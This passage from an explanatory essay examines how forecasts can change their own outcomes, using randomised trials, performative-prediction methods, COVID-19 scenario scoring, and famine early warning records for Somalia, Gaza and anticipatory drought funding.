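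In Kopec's example, three voters, A, B and C, choose between candidates X and Y by tossing fair coins. An analyst hypothesises that A will vote for X, and so predicts that X will win. If the analyst tells nobody, X has a 3/4 chance of winning if the hypothesis is true, needing only one of the other two votes, and a 1/4 chance if it is false, needing both, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. Kopec then considers three ways the voters might react if the analyst announces the prediction over a loudspeaker. The last column of the table shows how confident the analyst should be in the hypothesis after X wins, starting from 50 per cent.

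| Reaction | X wins if hypothesis is true | X wins if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after X wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No announcement | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3 | 75% |
| B votes for X; A and C still toss | 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 67% |
| A tosses first. If A votes for X, the others toss; if A votes for Y, both vote for X | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 | 43% |
| A tosses first. If A votes for X, both join A; if A votes for Y, the others toss | 1 | 1/4 | 4 | 80% |

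If announcing a forecast guarantees the outcome, the outcome is equally likely whether or not the theory behind the forecast is true, so the likelihood ratio is 1. For example, if an economist's forecast that a bank will fail is certain to start a run that breaks the bank, the failure is not evidence for the economist's theory.

Kopec admits that the voters are highly unrealistic, but the example shows that an analyst can't tell how strongly a successful prediction supports a theory without knowing how people would have reacted if the theory had been false. The same goes for failed predictions. If aid always prevents an emergency, a district that receives aid will escape whether or not the warning was sound, so its escape is no evidence about the forecaster's skill. King and Mertens (2023) point out in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* that a self-fulfilling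 prediction produces no error signal, so neither a human forecaster nor a learning algorithm is prompted to correct the mistake behind it.

### Randomising who sees the forecast

The most direct way to tell the rescue world from the false-alarm world is to choose 50 of the 100 districts at random and release warnings only for those. In the rescue world, all 50 unwarned districts reach emergency, compared with about 18 of the warned ones. In the false-alarm world, about 18 districts in each group reach emergency. Few agencies would agree to withhold a warning about a district they expected to starve, so researchers have run such trials mostly where less is at stake.

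In the best-known experiment, from the 1960s, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson assigned forecasts at random. According to King and Mertens, children at an elementary school took an intelligence test that their teachers believed could identify pupils about to "bloom". The researchers then gave the teachers a list of supposed bloomers, which was really a random selection of about 20 per cent of the children. Eight months later, the listed children had gained significantly more IQ points than the others. Because the list contained no information about the children, its accuracy cannot explain the difference. King and Mertens add that later reviewers warned against overstating the size of the effect. Few researchers could repeat the experiment with unfavourable forecasts, since they would have to deceive teachers in a way that might hold children back.

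Researchers can avoid deceiving participants by randomising access to a real forecast. Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation*, randomly divided 250 Indian villages into groups that received a forecast of when the monsoon would begin, an insurance product, or neither. Farmers who received the forecast changed their expectations, and those who got better news than expected cultivated more. The trial measured how a forecast affects beliefs and actions, but this forecast could not affect its own accuracy because farmers can't change when the rain comes.

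Crime forecasts can affect their own accuracy, because the police who read them may prevent the crimes. Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues tested this in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (2020). Software predicted which small areas of the city would have the most crime on each shift, and the researchers randomly assigned 20 police districts to four groups of five:

- In "awareness" districts, officers heard at roll call which areas the software had picked, and went about their normal duties.
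- In marked-car districts, a police car patrolled those areas and did little else.
- In unmarked-car districts, plain-clothes officers did the same in an ordinary car.
- In control districts, the staff could not see the forecasts.

The awareness group is the most useful for this question because its officers received only the forecast. Property crime in their districts did not differ significantly from that in the control districts. It fell in the districts with marked cars, by 31 per cent according to Ratcliffe and colleagues and by 46 per cent according to CrimeSolutions, the US Department of Justice's catalogue of evaluated crime programmes. The forecast alone may therefore have done little. But the trial can't show whether the forecast contributed to the marked cars' success, because the researchers did not send the same cars to areas chosen without the forecast.

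The results for violent crime are harder to interpret. CrimeSolutions reports that it was 56 per cent higher in awareness districts than in control districts, a statistically significant difference. Ratcliffe and colleagues stress that the predicted areas had extremely few violent crimes to begin with, so small changes produce large percentages. According to King and Mertens, crime forecasts have another problem, because officers who pay more attention to an area record more of its crime. Randomisation can show that a forecast changed the recorded figure, but researchers still need a measure of crime that doesn't depend on where the police are looking.

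These trials also assume that the forecast does not affect people in the comparison group. Farmers can tell their neighbours about a forecast, which is one reason to randomise whole villages instead of individual farmers. The problem is worse for a bank run. If a researcher shows a forecast of failure to 50 of a bank's 10,000 depositors, those 50 may withdraw their money without harming the bank. The trial would then correctly measure the effect on individual withdrawals but miss the effect that matters, that of showing the forecast to all 10,000.

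### Accidents of timing and alert thresholds

An accidental delay in releasing warnings can sometimes replace the lottery. Suppose a computer fault holds up the warnings for 50 of the 100 districts by two months. If the late districts fare much worse, early warning probably helped. This assumes that the delay had nothing to do with how bad conditions were. If analysts had held back the most alarming reports to check them, the late districts would have done worse anyway. The comparison is also unreliable if the news leaks during the delay, or if something else that affects hunger happens to only one of the groups. It measures only the effect of getting a warning two months earlier, since every district eventually gets one.

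If everybody receives a forecast at the same time, researchers can only compare conditions shortly before and after its release. A short window leaves less time for other events to interfere. This method works much better for share prices, which can react within minutes, than for harvests.

Alert thresholds offer another comparison. If donors act when an agency puts at least 20 per cent of an area's people in phase 3 or worse, then areas at 19 and 21 per cent should be almost equally badly off, but only the second group gets an alert. A sharp difference in what happens to them afterwards suggests that the alert had an effect. This method, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, fails if analysts can choose which side of the threshold an area falls on. UC Santa Barbara reports that IPC committees tend to put doubtful cases just under 20 per cent, so areas on either side may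 differ in other ways besides the alert. Even a sound comparison measures the effect of an alert only near the threshold, not in an area where 60 per cent of people are hungry.

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran a Dropout Early Warning System that gave schools a risk score for each pupil. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) used nearly a decade of data to study the system's accuracy and effects. The scores ranked pupils accurately by their risk of dropping out, but that accuracy did not show whether the forecasts had changed anything. The system may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but the researchers could not reliably rule out that it had no benefit. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds that the department gave schools no instructions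 for acting on the scores and kept no systematic record of what they did, so even a clear benefit could not have been traced to particular actions.

### Sealed forecasts

A forecaster can also seal a forecast, keeping it from everyone who might act on it until after the event. The sealed forecast can't affect the outcome, so its accuracy reflects only the forecaster's skill. If the agency had sealed its forecasts for all 100 districts, and no aid had come for other reasons, 100 emergencies would have been evidence for the rescue world and 35 for the false-alarm world.

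Hospitals already test AI systems this way, and call it a silent trial or shadow mode. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, researchers ran an AI system on incoming X-rays without showing the results to radiologists or other clinicians, and reviewed its output afterwards. *High Time for Pathology AI* explains that a silent trial can measure how well a system diagnoses new cases, but can't establish whether doctors would make different decisions if they saw the results. Hospitals run these trials in widely varying ways and lack clear guidelines for them, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

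To measure the effect of publication, a forecaster needs one period in which forecasts are kept sealed and another, under similar conditions, in which they are published. The test also requires that nobody else publishes much the same forecast during the sealed period. For example, a sealed famine warning is of little use as a test if a rival agency issues the same warning that week.

### Learning from recorded forecasts

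Often the only evidence is a set of past cases that records what the forecaster knew about each person, the forecast and the outcome. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) asked when such records are enough to tell whether the forecast changed the outcome. They train a second model to predict the outcome from both the person's characteristics and the original forecast. If this works, one can change the forecast in the second model and see how the outcome would have changed.

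If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, it is usually impossible to tell whether the forecast changed the outcome. Suppose a lender summarises each applicant's finances in a number x and publishes a risk score equal to x. Applicants with higher scores pay more interest, which makes them more likely to default, so each applicant's true chance of default is 0.5x + 0.4 × score. Because the score equals x, the lender's records show only that the chance of default is 0.9x. The records would look the same if the score had no effect and the chance of default were 0.9x because of x alone. More data would not help, because no two applicants with the same x receive different scores.

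Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that researchers can separate the two effects in three situations. The simplest is when the scores contain some randomness, for example because the lender adds noise to protect privacy. Two applicants with x = 0.5 might then receive scores of 0.4 and 0.6, and default with probabilities of 41 and 49 per cent. The 8-point difference must come from the scores. Another is when the lender sorts applicants into a few bands, because finances vary smoothly while scores jump from one band to the next, as in the threshold comparison. If researchers can assume that the effects of the band and of finances add together, they can also apply the result to people far from the thresholds.

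The last situation arises if the lender's model is more complicated than the real relationship between finances and default. For example, if the score is x² and the direct effect of x on default is a straight line, any curve in the default rate must come from the score. But the researcher can't use the records to confirm that the direct effect is a straight line, and has to know that from somewhere else.

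The researchers tested the method on US census records, using a formula to simulate the effect of the predictions. When the original predictions followed a simple fixed rule, including them made the second model worse at anticipating what a new predictor would cause. When the predictions included noise, were grouped into bands or came from a more complicated model, the second model did about as well as one trained on data from the new predictor. Even a little noise was enough. The method assumes that one person's score doesn't affect anybody else's outcome, and that the scores don't change the characteristics that go into them. The test shows that the method works when these assumptions hold, but not whether they hold for real borrowers.

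Human forecasters create a further difficulty because they may know things that are not recorded. IPC analysts, for example, discuss local conditions before they rate an area. If they rate a district as worse because of an unrecorded report that its wells have failed, and the district then does worse, the rating could appear to have caused the harm. The method also works only if someone saved the predictions, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that standard research datasets seldom include them.

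### Scoring a forecast whose condition was not met

Conditional forecasts, such as the earlier pair of famine probabilities with and without aid, need a different kind of check. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a government that orders social distancing because it hears a forecast of many COVID-19 cases without distancing and few with it.

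Boeken and colleagues call a conditional forecast observationally correct if it is right about the actions people might take after hearing it, and counterfactually correct if it is right about those they will not take. In the example, an evaluator can check only the figure for distancing, so the forecaster could have doubled the other figure without anyone detecting an error. The forecast must also affect the outcome only through the stated action. If the announcement frightens people into staying at home without an order, even the forecast of many cases "without distancing" may be wrong.

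The most thorough attempt to score conditional forecasts in public health is *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023), which covers the 14 rounds of projections that the hub had published since it began in December 2020. In each round, four to nine teams of modellers projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths for the next three to twelve months, usually under four scenarios. These might combine high or low vaccination with a more or less transmissible variant. A projection could miss because its scenario never happened or because the models were poor, so Howerton and colleagues examined the scenarios and the models separately.

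The evaluation began with the 28 assumptions that varied between scenarios. It found data to check 19 of them, and for 14 of those the true value mostly lay between the high and low values assumed. It could not check the assumptions about measures such as distancing, because no data tracked compliance closely enough. It therefore provides little evidence about public behaviour, which is where a reaction to the projections would appear.

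Next, they selected the projections that they could score fairly. If a variant that the scenarios had not anticipated came to account for more than half of US infections, they discarded all later weeks of that round, which removed 79 of 400 projection weeks. In the remaining weeks they kept the scenario closest to what had happened, or two scenarios if the data did not show which was closer. These "plausible scenario-weeks" made up 31 per cent of the total.

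They then scored this set like ordinary forecasts. Each projection came with a range that should have contained the true figure 95 per cent of the time. The ranges from the hub's combined projections contained it about 79 per cent of the time, and those from a typical single model only about 40 per cent. The combined projections were therefore overconfident, but much less so than those of the individual teams.

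If the models were sound and the researchers had picked the right scenarios, the plausible scenario-weeks should have scored better than the rest, but they did so in only 24 of 42 comparisons. Howerton and colleagues infer that in the other 43 per cent the projections may have been right for the wrong reasons, for instance because a mistaken assumption about vaccination offset a mistake in the model. Someone who had only compared the projections with the outcomes would have credited the models with this accuracy.

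Howerton and colleagues suggest a better test, which is to rerun the old models with the vaccination rates and variants that actually occurred. The remaining error would then come mainly from the models. This works only if the teams kept their models unchanged and somebody measured the conditions. *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* therefore recommends that modellers consider choosing conditions they can measure later.

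Re-running a model can't show whether its projection was right for a scenario that didn't happen. Two rounds of projections from the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub informed the decision to recommend updated boosters for a wide range of ages from September 2022. Howerton and colleagues note that the important figure for such a decision is the difference between the projections with and without the boosters. Because the boosters were recommended, hospital records from the following winter can test only the projection with them.

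## Do famine warnings prevent the famines they predict?

*Five levels of famine prevention* (Howe, Fitzpatrick and Maxwell, 2024) names two main sources of early warning about hunger worldwide. One is the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the US government set up in 1985 after famines in East and West Africa. The other is the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC). Both rate areas on the same five-phase scale, but FEWS NET's own analysts decide its ratings, while committees of government, UN and charity staff have to agree on the IPC's.

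A warning prevents a famine only if it brings help that would not have come otherwise, and if that help keeps enough people fed. The first condition is harder to check because donors often have relief programmes running in a country before anyone projects a famine there, and they also learn about crises from the news.

### How analysts project hunger

In phase 3 (crisis), households go short of food or malnutrition is high. In phase 4 (emergency), food gaps are large, malnutrition is very high and more people die than usual. An area gets the most severe phase that affects at least 20 per cent of its households. Famine has a stricter definition. At least 20 per cent of households must have almost no food, at least 30 per cent of young children must be acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 must be dying each day from hunger, alone or combined with disease.

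Every four months, FEWS NET's analysts project food insecurity for the next eight months. *How We Make Projections* sets out their method in eight steps. The analysts first describe current conditions, then write down assumptions about the months ahead, such as how much rain will fall, what grain will cost and where there will be fighting. From these they work out what poor households will earn and eat, and they rate the most likely result on the IPC scale. In the last step they list events that could change the projected outcome.

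That last step produces the "risk of famine" statement, which newspapers easily misread. FEWS NET issues it when famine is not the most likely outcome but would follow from another plausible course of events. *Risk of Famine (IPC Phase 5)* (2025) gives the example of a year with a moderate chance of severe drought in the Horn of Africa. If the analysts are right, no famine will follow most of these statements, even if nobody sends help. A "projection of famine" is much stronger, because it means the analysts think famine is the most likely outcome.

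### What the projections assume about aid

FEWS NET and the IPC both build expected aid into their projections. FEWS NET's (2026) maps show the most likely outcome with current and planned food aid included. IPC analysts count planned aid that agencies will probably be able to fund and deliver, but leave out aid that agencies have only appealed for.

Aid can explain a projection that turns out too high only if the analysts had not allowed for that aid. Suppose that without any aid, 40 per cent of a district's households would be in phase 4. A food programme already under way will cut this to 25 per cent, so the analysts project phase 4 for the district. Donors read the projection and send more food, the share falls to 10 per cent, and the district ends up in phase 3. Only the extra food made the projection too high. The existing programme may have helped more households, but the analysts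 had already allowed for it.

A projection is therefore close to a forecast conditional on aid arriving as planned. It will tend to be too high if donors send more than planned, and too low if they cancel programmes, as the United States did with many in 2025.

Because the ratings include the effect of aid, a mild rating can also hide a serious problem. FEWS NET's *Mozambique Food Security Outlook Update April 2022* (2022) rates parts of Cabo Delgado, a province with an armed insurgency, as "Stressed!", or phase 2 with an exclamation mark. The mark shows that regular food deliveries were keeping those areas from a worse phase. A donor who saw only the number might have concluded that the deliveries could stop.

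FEWS NET deals with this by publishing a separate count of people in need. *Food Assistance Outlook Brief June 2026* (2026) defines them as everyone in phase 3 or worse, plus everyone in a lower phase who would probably be there without food aid. For example, a district of 100,000 people might have 15,000 in phase 3 and another 20,000 who would be in phase 3 if the food aid stopped. The district is in phase 2, because 15 per cent is below the threshold for phase 3, but FEWS NET counts 35,000 people in need. FEWS NET projected that between 115 and 125 million people would be in need in December 2026, about 12 per cent of the population of the countries it covers.

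The IPC's tables would show 15,000 for the same district. Version 3.0 of its manual describes these figures as the number of people who need help beyond what is already being done. The manual has no method for estimating how many people would be hungry without aid, and it warns against using IPC ratings to judge whether aid has worked.

FEWS NET's count includes an estimate of what would happen without aid, and such estimates are rare in published forecasts. FEWS NET describes the estimate as analysts' judgement from comparing household surveys, past crises and models of family income, and publishes it as a range. Much of the aid would have arrived without any forecast, so measuring a warning's effect would require a separate estimate of what would happen without only the aid that people sent because of the warning.

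### How often the projections come true

Researchers usually score a projection by checking whether its phase matches the one in the same organisation's next assessment of current conditions. Three studies have done this on a large scale. *Validating Famine Early Warning Systems Network projections of food security in Africa* (Backer and Billing, 2021) covered the most years. *An independent evaluation of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network food security projections* (Bertetti, Agnolucci and colleagues, 2024) used areas closer to those that FEWS NET's analysts work with. *Food Insecurity Projections for Anticipatory Action* (Seyffer, Schauss and colleagues, 2026) scored both systems in a single country.

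| Study | Coverage | Projections scored | Unit compared | Phase matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backer and Billing | 25 African countries, 2009–2020 | FEWS NET, medium-term | Half-degree grid squares | 84% |
| Bertetti and colleagues | 24 African countries and Yemen, from 2016 | FEWS NET, near-term | Districts divided by livelihood | 78% |
| Seyffer and colleagues | Somalia, 2017–2025 | FEWS NET, medium-term | Districts | 61.8% |
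| Seyffer and colleagues | Somalia, 2017–2025 | IPC, next season | Districts | 64.5% |

Bertetti and colleagues found the lower accuracy, even though near-term projections ought to be easier. They suggest that grid squares can mislead because a large region where everyone grows the same crop fills many squares, so a single correct projection counts many times. They counted each combination of district and livelihood once, whatever its size. Neither method accounts for population, so an error about a crowded district weighs no more than one about a sparsely populated one.

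Bertetti and colleagues found that simply repeating the latest assessment would have been right about 76 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for the forecasts. Hunger usually changes slowly, and many areas stay in the same phase for years. FEWS NET's accuracy was about 92 per cent in Uganda, which has enough food most of the time, but 60 per cent in South Sudan and 57 per cent in Somalia.

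The two-percentage-point difference is a poor measure of the analysts' value, because someone who always predicts no change will never warn that a district is about to get worse. Such warnings are the main reason for having the system. Overall accuracy mostly measures how stable the areas are. The projections of severe hunger matter more to donors, and they are much less accurate.

Backer and Billing found that projections became much less accurate as hunger got worse, and that the errors tended to overstate it. In Somalia, Seyffer and colleagues found that fewer than half of the projections of phases 3 and 4 matched the later assessment. A projection of phase 4 was more often followed by a milder phase than by phase 4. Across all phases, FEWS NET projected too high a phase in 26.6 per cent of cases and too low a phase in 11.6 per cent, while the IPC projected too high a phase in 22.0 per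 cent and too low a phase in 13.6 per cent. Most misses were by a single phase.

Howe and colleagues, citing Backer and Billing, report that projections of famine itself (phase 5) were only 29 per cent accurate. They suggest that these projections may prompt action, even if late, that stops the famine from developing, but they don't test this. The figure must also rest on few cases, since famine projections are so rare. In Somalia, phase 5 made up less than 3 per cent of all projections of phase 4 or worse, and Seyffer and colleagues considered the phase 5 results too few to rely on.

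### Why severe projections come out too high

If aid explains these errors, the warnings were self-defeating in the way the forecasters hoped. This is plausible, and Backer and Billing report that differences in humanitarian response appear to be connected with accuracy. However, they report the same of climate and conflict, and the connection with aid could have other causes. For example, aid agencies send most food to the places with the worst crises, where projections would be difficult even without aid.

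Seyffer and colleagues consider the same explanation for Somalia and think it unlikely, because few schemes for acting before a crisis were operating there between 2017 and 2025. They seem to dismiss it too quickly, since ordinary relief can also bring an area down a phase, and Somalia received a great deal of it in the droughts of 2017 and 2022. Settling the question would require knowing how much of that relief exceeded what the analysts had assumed.

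Their data contain one useful comparison, which they don't use for this purpose. The two systems rated the same districts, which received the same aid, and their average ratings of current conditions were close, at phase 2.26 for FEWS NET and 2.28 for the IPC. But FEWS NET's projections averaged 2.43, which was 0.17 of a phase worse than the conditions it later found, while the IPC's averaged 2.30, only 0.02 worse. Unexpected aid would have lowered the outcome for both, so it can't easily explain why one system overestimated hunger by so much more. The comparison is imperfect because FEWS NET's projections reached four to eight months ahead and most of the IPC's only two to five, so extra food had more time to arrive during FEWS NET's projection periods. The analysts may also have assumed different amounts of aid. Still, the comparison suggests that a good part of FEWS NET's bias comes from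 how it makes projections.

#### Caution

Seyffer and colleagues think the bias reflects caution. An analyst who misses a famine may contribute to thousands of deaths, while one who raises a false alarm wastes money and some credibility, so it makes sense to lean towards predicting the worse outcome. The pattern of errors fits this account, but it would fit an honest misjudgement equally well. To tell the two apart, someone would have to record what the analysts privately expected before they agreed on a rating.

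The best evidence on the IPC's committees suggests that they undercount hungry people. *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger* (2025) reports interviews with more than 20 humanitarian officials and analysts, which revealed a common suspicion that IPC figures were inflated to attract money. It also examines nearly 10,000 assessments from 33 countries, covering 917 million people. Using the average of the hunger indicators from household surveys, it counts 293.1 million people in phase 3 or worse, compared with the committees' count of 226.9 million. According to UC Santa Barbara, the researchers think that the committees undercount when in doubt because they fear being accused of exaggeration.

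If so, projections may seem too high partly because the assessments they are checked against are too low. Suppose analysts project phase 3 for a district, and 22 per cent of its households do fall into crisis. Because the indicators conflict, the committee settles on 19 per cent and classifies the district as phase 2. The projection was correct but would count as too high. The undercount study can't show how often this happens, because the same cautious committees also make the IPC's projections, which may be too low as well. FEWS NET does its own assessments, so the study's finding may not apply to them.

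Seyffer and colleagues acknowledge a more general weakness in scoring a projection against a later assessment by the same organisation. Both may rest on the same data and the same people's judgement, so a match shows consistency rather than truth. Independent surveys help, but their results can be fragile too. *Anatomy of a famine*, a study of Ayod County in South Sudan in 2017, describes a survey that first found 2.03 deaths per 10,000 people per day, just above the famine threshold. The final report gave 1.89, just below it, after the surveyors had lengthened the period they asked about from 107 to 126 days. More than half of the places surveyed had also received food in the previous two weeks.

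#### Droughts that end sooner than expected

In Somalia, the largest errors came towards the end of, or just after, the 2017 drought and the long drought of 2021 to 2023. In one round in 2018, FEWS NET projected too high a phase in more than 30 districts. Seyffer and colleagues infer that analysts tend to overestimate how long a drought's effects will last. If they do, we would expect the largest errors around the end of a drought, which is when they occurred.

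It doesn't fully rule out aid, though. Relief usually builds up during a drought, so more food than expected might arrive at about the same time as the rain. Researchers could separate the two by comparing districts that had similar rain but received different amounts of unplanned aid. FEWS NET's *Guidance Documents* describe how its analysts already write an assumption about food aid into each scenario, so researchers could compare those assumptions with delivery records. If aid is the cause, the overshoot should be concentrated in districts where deliveries exceeded the plan.

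Some large errors clearly had other causes. Bertetti and colleagues found the sharpest fall in accuracy in projections made in summer 2020 for that autumn. Analysts expected the COVID-19 pandemic to push parts of Yemen and Sudan into phase 4, and it didn't. In the second half of 2019, projections for Somalia failed because analysts misjudged the rain, which was so heavy after a long drought that it caused flash floods and drove people from their homes.

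The scale also produces some of the bias at severe phases, because a projection of phase 5 can never be too low and a projection of phase 1 can never be too high. Even where there was no aid, unbiased forecasters' highest projections would tend to be too high and their lowest too low. Seyffer and colleagues found this pattern in Somalia, where projections of phases 1 and 2, when wrong, were mostly too low. The poor record at phases 4 and 5 is therefore, on its own, weak evidence about the effect of aid. However, the limits of the scale can't explain why FEWS NET's projections overall were too high more than twice as often as they were too low.

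Aid probably explains some of that imbalance, but misjudged weather and the analysts' methods have better evidence behind them.

### Somalia, 2011

Researchers can trace the effects of a single warning more closely than those of thousands of ratings, because they can ask who read it and what they did. In Somalia in 2011, donors did very little until it was too late. Seyffer and colleagues cite Hillbruner and Moloney's 2012 review of the events before the famine, which found that FEWS NET's warnings were timely and accurate but that decision-makers did not act on them. The UN declared a famine in July 2011. Howe and colleagues cite an estimate that it killed more than 258,000 people before it ended in 2012.

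*Humanitarian management of drought needs better water security data* describes the response as underfinanced. Aid agencies also had limited access to the worst-affected south, because the armed group al-Shabaab controlled much of it and had forced several of them out. American counter-terrorism law made other agencies afraid to work there.

So few people acted on the warnings that they had almost as little effect as a sealed forecast, so the famine is good evidence that the analysts had understood the danger. It is weaker evidence of what a prompt response would have achieved. Extra money in early 2011 would surely have saved lives in places that agencies could reach, but it would not by itself have given them access to areas under al-Shabaab. The failure to respond led to calls for funds that pay out automatically once a forecast crosses a threshold.

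### Somalia, 2022

Eleven years later, after five failed rainy seasons in a row, the warnings were at least as strong. FEWS NET (2022) reported that it and other organisations had been warning for months of a risk of famine in eight areas. In September it went further and projected a famine in the southern Bay Region unless there was enough relief funding.

The projection was thus explicitly conditional. Relief increased over the following months, and neither FEWS NET nor the IPC ever classified a famine. The absence of a famine therefore neither refutes nor confirms the projection. It is also unclear how much of the relief the projection prompted, since donors had been hearing about the drought all year.

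When the IPC's partners reviewed the situation in early 2023, they credited continued aid, slightly better rain than they had expected at the end of 2022, and falling food prices. The rain and lower prices would have helped even without the warnings. The most defensible reading is that a large relief effort, which the warnings helped to justify, kept many people alive and was probably one of several reasons why conditions stayed below the famine thresholds.

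Many people died even though Somalia stayed below the famine thresholds. Researchers at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine and Imperial College London estimated 43,000 excess deaths there in 2022, perhaps half of them among children under five. The estimate is uncertain because it comes from a statistical model that compares deaths during the drought with the number expected without it.

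Famine is defined by the death rate in an area, not by the number of dead. A district of 100,000 people may be in famine if two in every 10,000 die each day, which amounts to 1,800 deaths in three months. If one in every 10,000 dies each day among three million people, 27,000 die in the same period, but no area need be in famine. Early warning succeeded in Somalia in 2022 if the only test is whether famine was declared. Judging it by deaths would require an estimate of how many more people would have died without the warnings, and no study of that case described here provides one.

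Drought and food shortages killed an estimated 43,000 people in Somalia in 2022, compared with 258,000 in 2011–12. The difference is consistent with a large effect from the better relief response in 2022, but it doesn't measure that effect. The two estimates cover different lengths of time and used different methods, and the droughts, food prices and reach of al-Shabaab also differed.

### Gaza, 2024 and 2025

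On 18 March 2024, five months into the war between Israel and Hamas, the IPC announced that famine was imminent in northern Gaza and would probably begin between then and May. More food entered the north in March and April. In June the IPC's Famine Review Committee, a panel of outside experts that reviews famine findings, concluded that the available evidence did not show that famine was occurring. It added that the risk remained high throughout Gaza.

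Israeli officials and some academics took this as proof that the March projection had been wrong, arguing that the IPC had relied on poor data and underestimated how much food was already getting in. The IPC replied that its projection had assumed continued fighting and almost no access for aid, and that the increase in deliveries had changed the outcome. The June finding is consistent with both a false alarm and a rescue.

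The critics were right that analysts could miss food. An analysis FEWS NET published in late May found it possible, and even likely, that northern Gaza had passed the famine thresholds in April. The Famine Review Committee rejected this finding, partly because FEWS NET had left out food from commercial and private suppliers. But that mistake was about April, after deliveries had risen. It doesn't show that the food arriving before mid-March was enough, or that the north would have avoided famine if deliveries had stayed at that level.

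The evidence that somebody acted on the warning is better in Gaza than in Somalia. On 28 March the International Court of Justice, which was hearing South Africa's case against Israel under the Genocide Convention, cited the IPC's findings and ordered Israel to allow in more aid. The warning had therefore reached people with some power over events, though the order doesn't show how much food followed. On 1 April an Israeli strike killed seven workers from the charity World Central Kitchen, and the US government pressed Israel hard over civilian safety and aid. Within days Israel agreed to open more routes into the north. Deliveries had already begun to rise in March, so this announcement may not have caused the whole increase.

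The extra food probably prevented a worse outcome in the spring of 2024, and the warning probably contributed to the pressure to let that food in. How much it contributed is unknown, because the court, the strike and the American government may also have had separate effects.

In 2025 the warnings had less effect. Israel stopped all supplies from entering Gaza in early March. FEWS NET's *Global Food Security Update* (2025), published on 20 May, reported that the blockade was rapidly worsening food shortages. Israel had just begun to let in some food, but far less than aid agencies were asking for. On 22 August the IPC confirmed a famine in Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City. Israel rejected the finding and accused the IPC of lowering its standards by relying on measurements of children's upper arms, for which the malnutrition threshold is 15 per cent instead of 30. The IPC answered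 that its rules already allowed this measure with that threshold.

In *Acute food insecurity and malnutrition remain alarmingly high as crises deepen*, UNHCR, the UN's refugee agency, reports that famine was confirmed in two separate places in 2025, one of them Sudan. This had not happened before in the history of the annual Global Report on Food Crises. UNHCR attributes the worst hunger mainly to conflict and restrictions on aid.

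The famine of 2025 doesn't prove that the projection of March 2024 was right, as some people have claimed, because conditions had changed too much in 17 months. It does show that famine was possible in Gaza when supplies were cut far enough, which some critics of the 2024 warning had doubted. Donors had food waiting near the border in both years, but a warning has limited effect when the people who hear it can't deliver food and the people who control the crossings don't accept it.

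### Bay Region, 2026

Bay Region, whose capital is Baidoa, was under warning again in 2026. In its June outlook, FEWS NET announced a risk of famine in the farming and herding areas of Bay and the neighbouring regions of Bakool and Gedo. It estimated that six to seven million people in Somalia needed food aid that month.

This was a weaker statement than the September 2022 projection, since famine was not the most likely outcome. According to the June outlook, famine would become likely if a second harvest in a row failed because the main rains, the *gu*, ended early or the lighter *xagaa* rains that follow were extremely poor. FEWS NET expected this risk to last until at least September. It might continue through the lean season from October to December, although the above-average rain forecast for late in the year could remove it by providing farm work and more food.

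In 2022 the stated condition for famine was a shortage of relief money, which donors could address, but in June 2026 it was the weather. If the rains are good and there is no famine, the natural explanation is the rain, and the outcome gives little support to either the analysts' critics or the aid agencies. If the rains fail and there is still no famine, relief becomes a plausible explanation, and an evaluator would want to know how much more food arrived than FEWS NET had assumed in June. Reactions to a warning don't affect rainfall, so evaluators can check whether the rains failed without knowing what donors would have done.

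## What happens when aid money is tied to a forecast in advance?

Donors did very little about the accurate warnings they received before the Somali famine of 2011. Anticipatory action tries to prevent such delays. Before a crisis is in sight, aid agencies and donors agree on a forecast to watch, a threshold, a sum of money and a list of actions. If the forecast crosses the threshold, a fund releases the money and staff begin the listed actions without a new appeal.

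### A trigger in Somalia

In 2024 the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) approved a drought protocol of this kind for Somalia. HeiGIT's *QGIS Trigger Workflow for Somalia*, a manual from the German mapping institute that helped to develop the trigger, gives two conditions that a district must meet at the same time:

- A forecast rainfall index, the SPI-12, is below −1. The index compares 12 months of rain with a 42-year average, and falls below −1 in roughly one year in six.
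- An index of projected food insecurity is at least 0.7.

To calculate the food index, staff work out what share of the district's people live in areas with each projected IPC phase. They multiply each share by a weight (0 for phases 1 and 2, 1 for phase 3, 3 for phase 4 and 6 for phase 5) and add up the results. If 40 per cent of people live in phase 3 areas, 10 per cent in phase 4 areas and the rest in phase 2 areas, the index is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, which is just enough to meet the threshold.

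The designers chose the two thresholds that best balanced detecting past crises against avoiding false alarms. They expected the trigger to come about 90 days before the crisis, and allowed each district only one activation a year. Requiring both conditions stops the fund from spending drought money on hunger with another cause, such as fighting, or on a dry spell that people can cope with.

Four regions met the conditions in January 2025. According to Anticipation Hub's *The Somali Red Crescent Society activates its Early Action Protocol for Drought*, the society received about US$410,000. By early April, the authorities in Somaliland and Puntland had issued drought appeals, and the IFRC reported that forecasts of a poor rainy season were starting to come true. If the rains stayed poor, 784,000 people were likely to be in phase 4.

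The drought warning therefore seems to have been right. But 410,000 dollars shared among 784,000 people would be about 50 cents each. Although the money may have mattered a great deal to the households that got help, it was far too little to make a projection for the whole country wrong.

### When the payment affects the forecast

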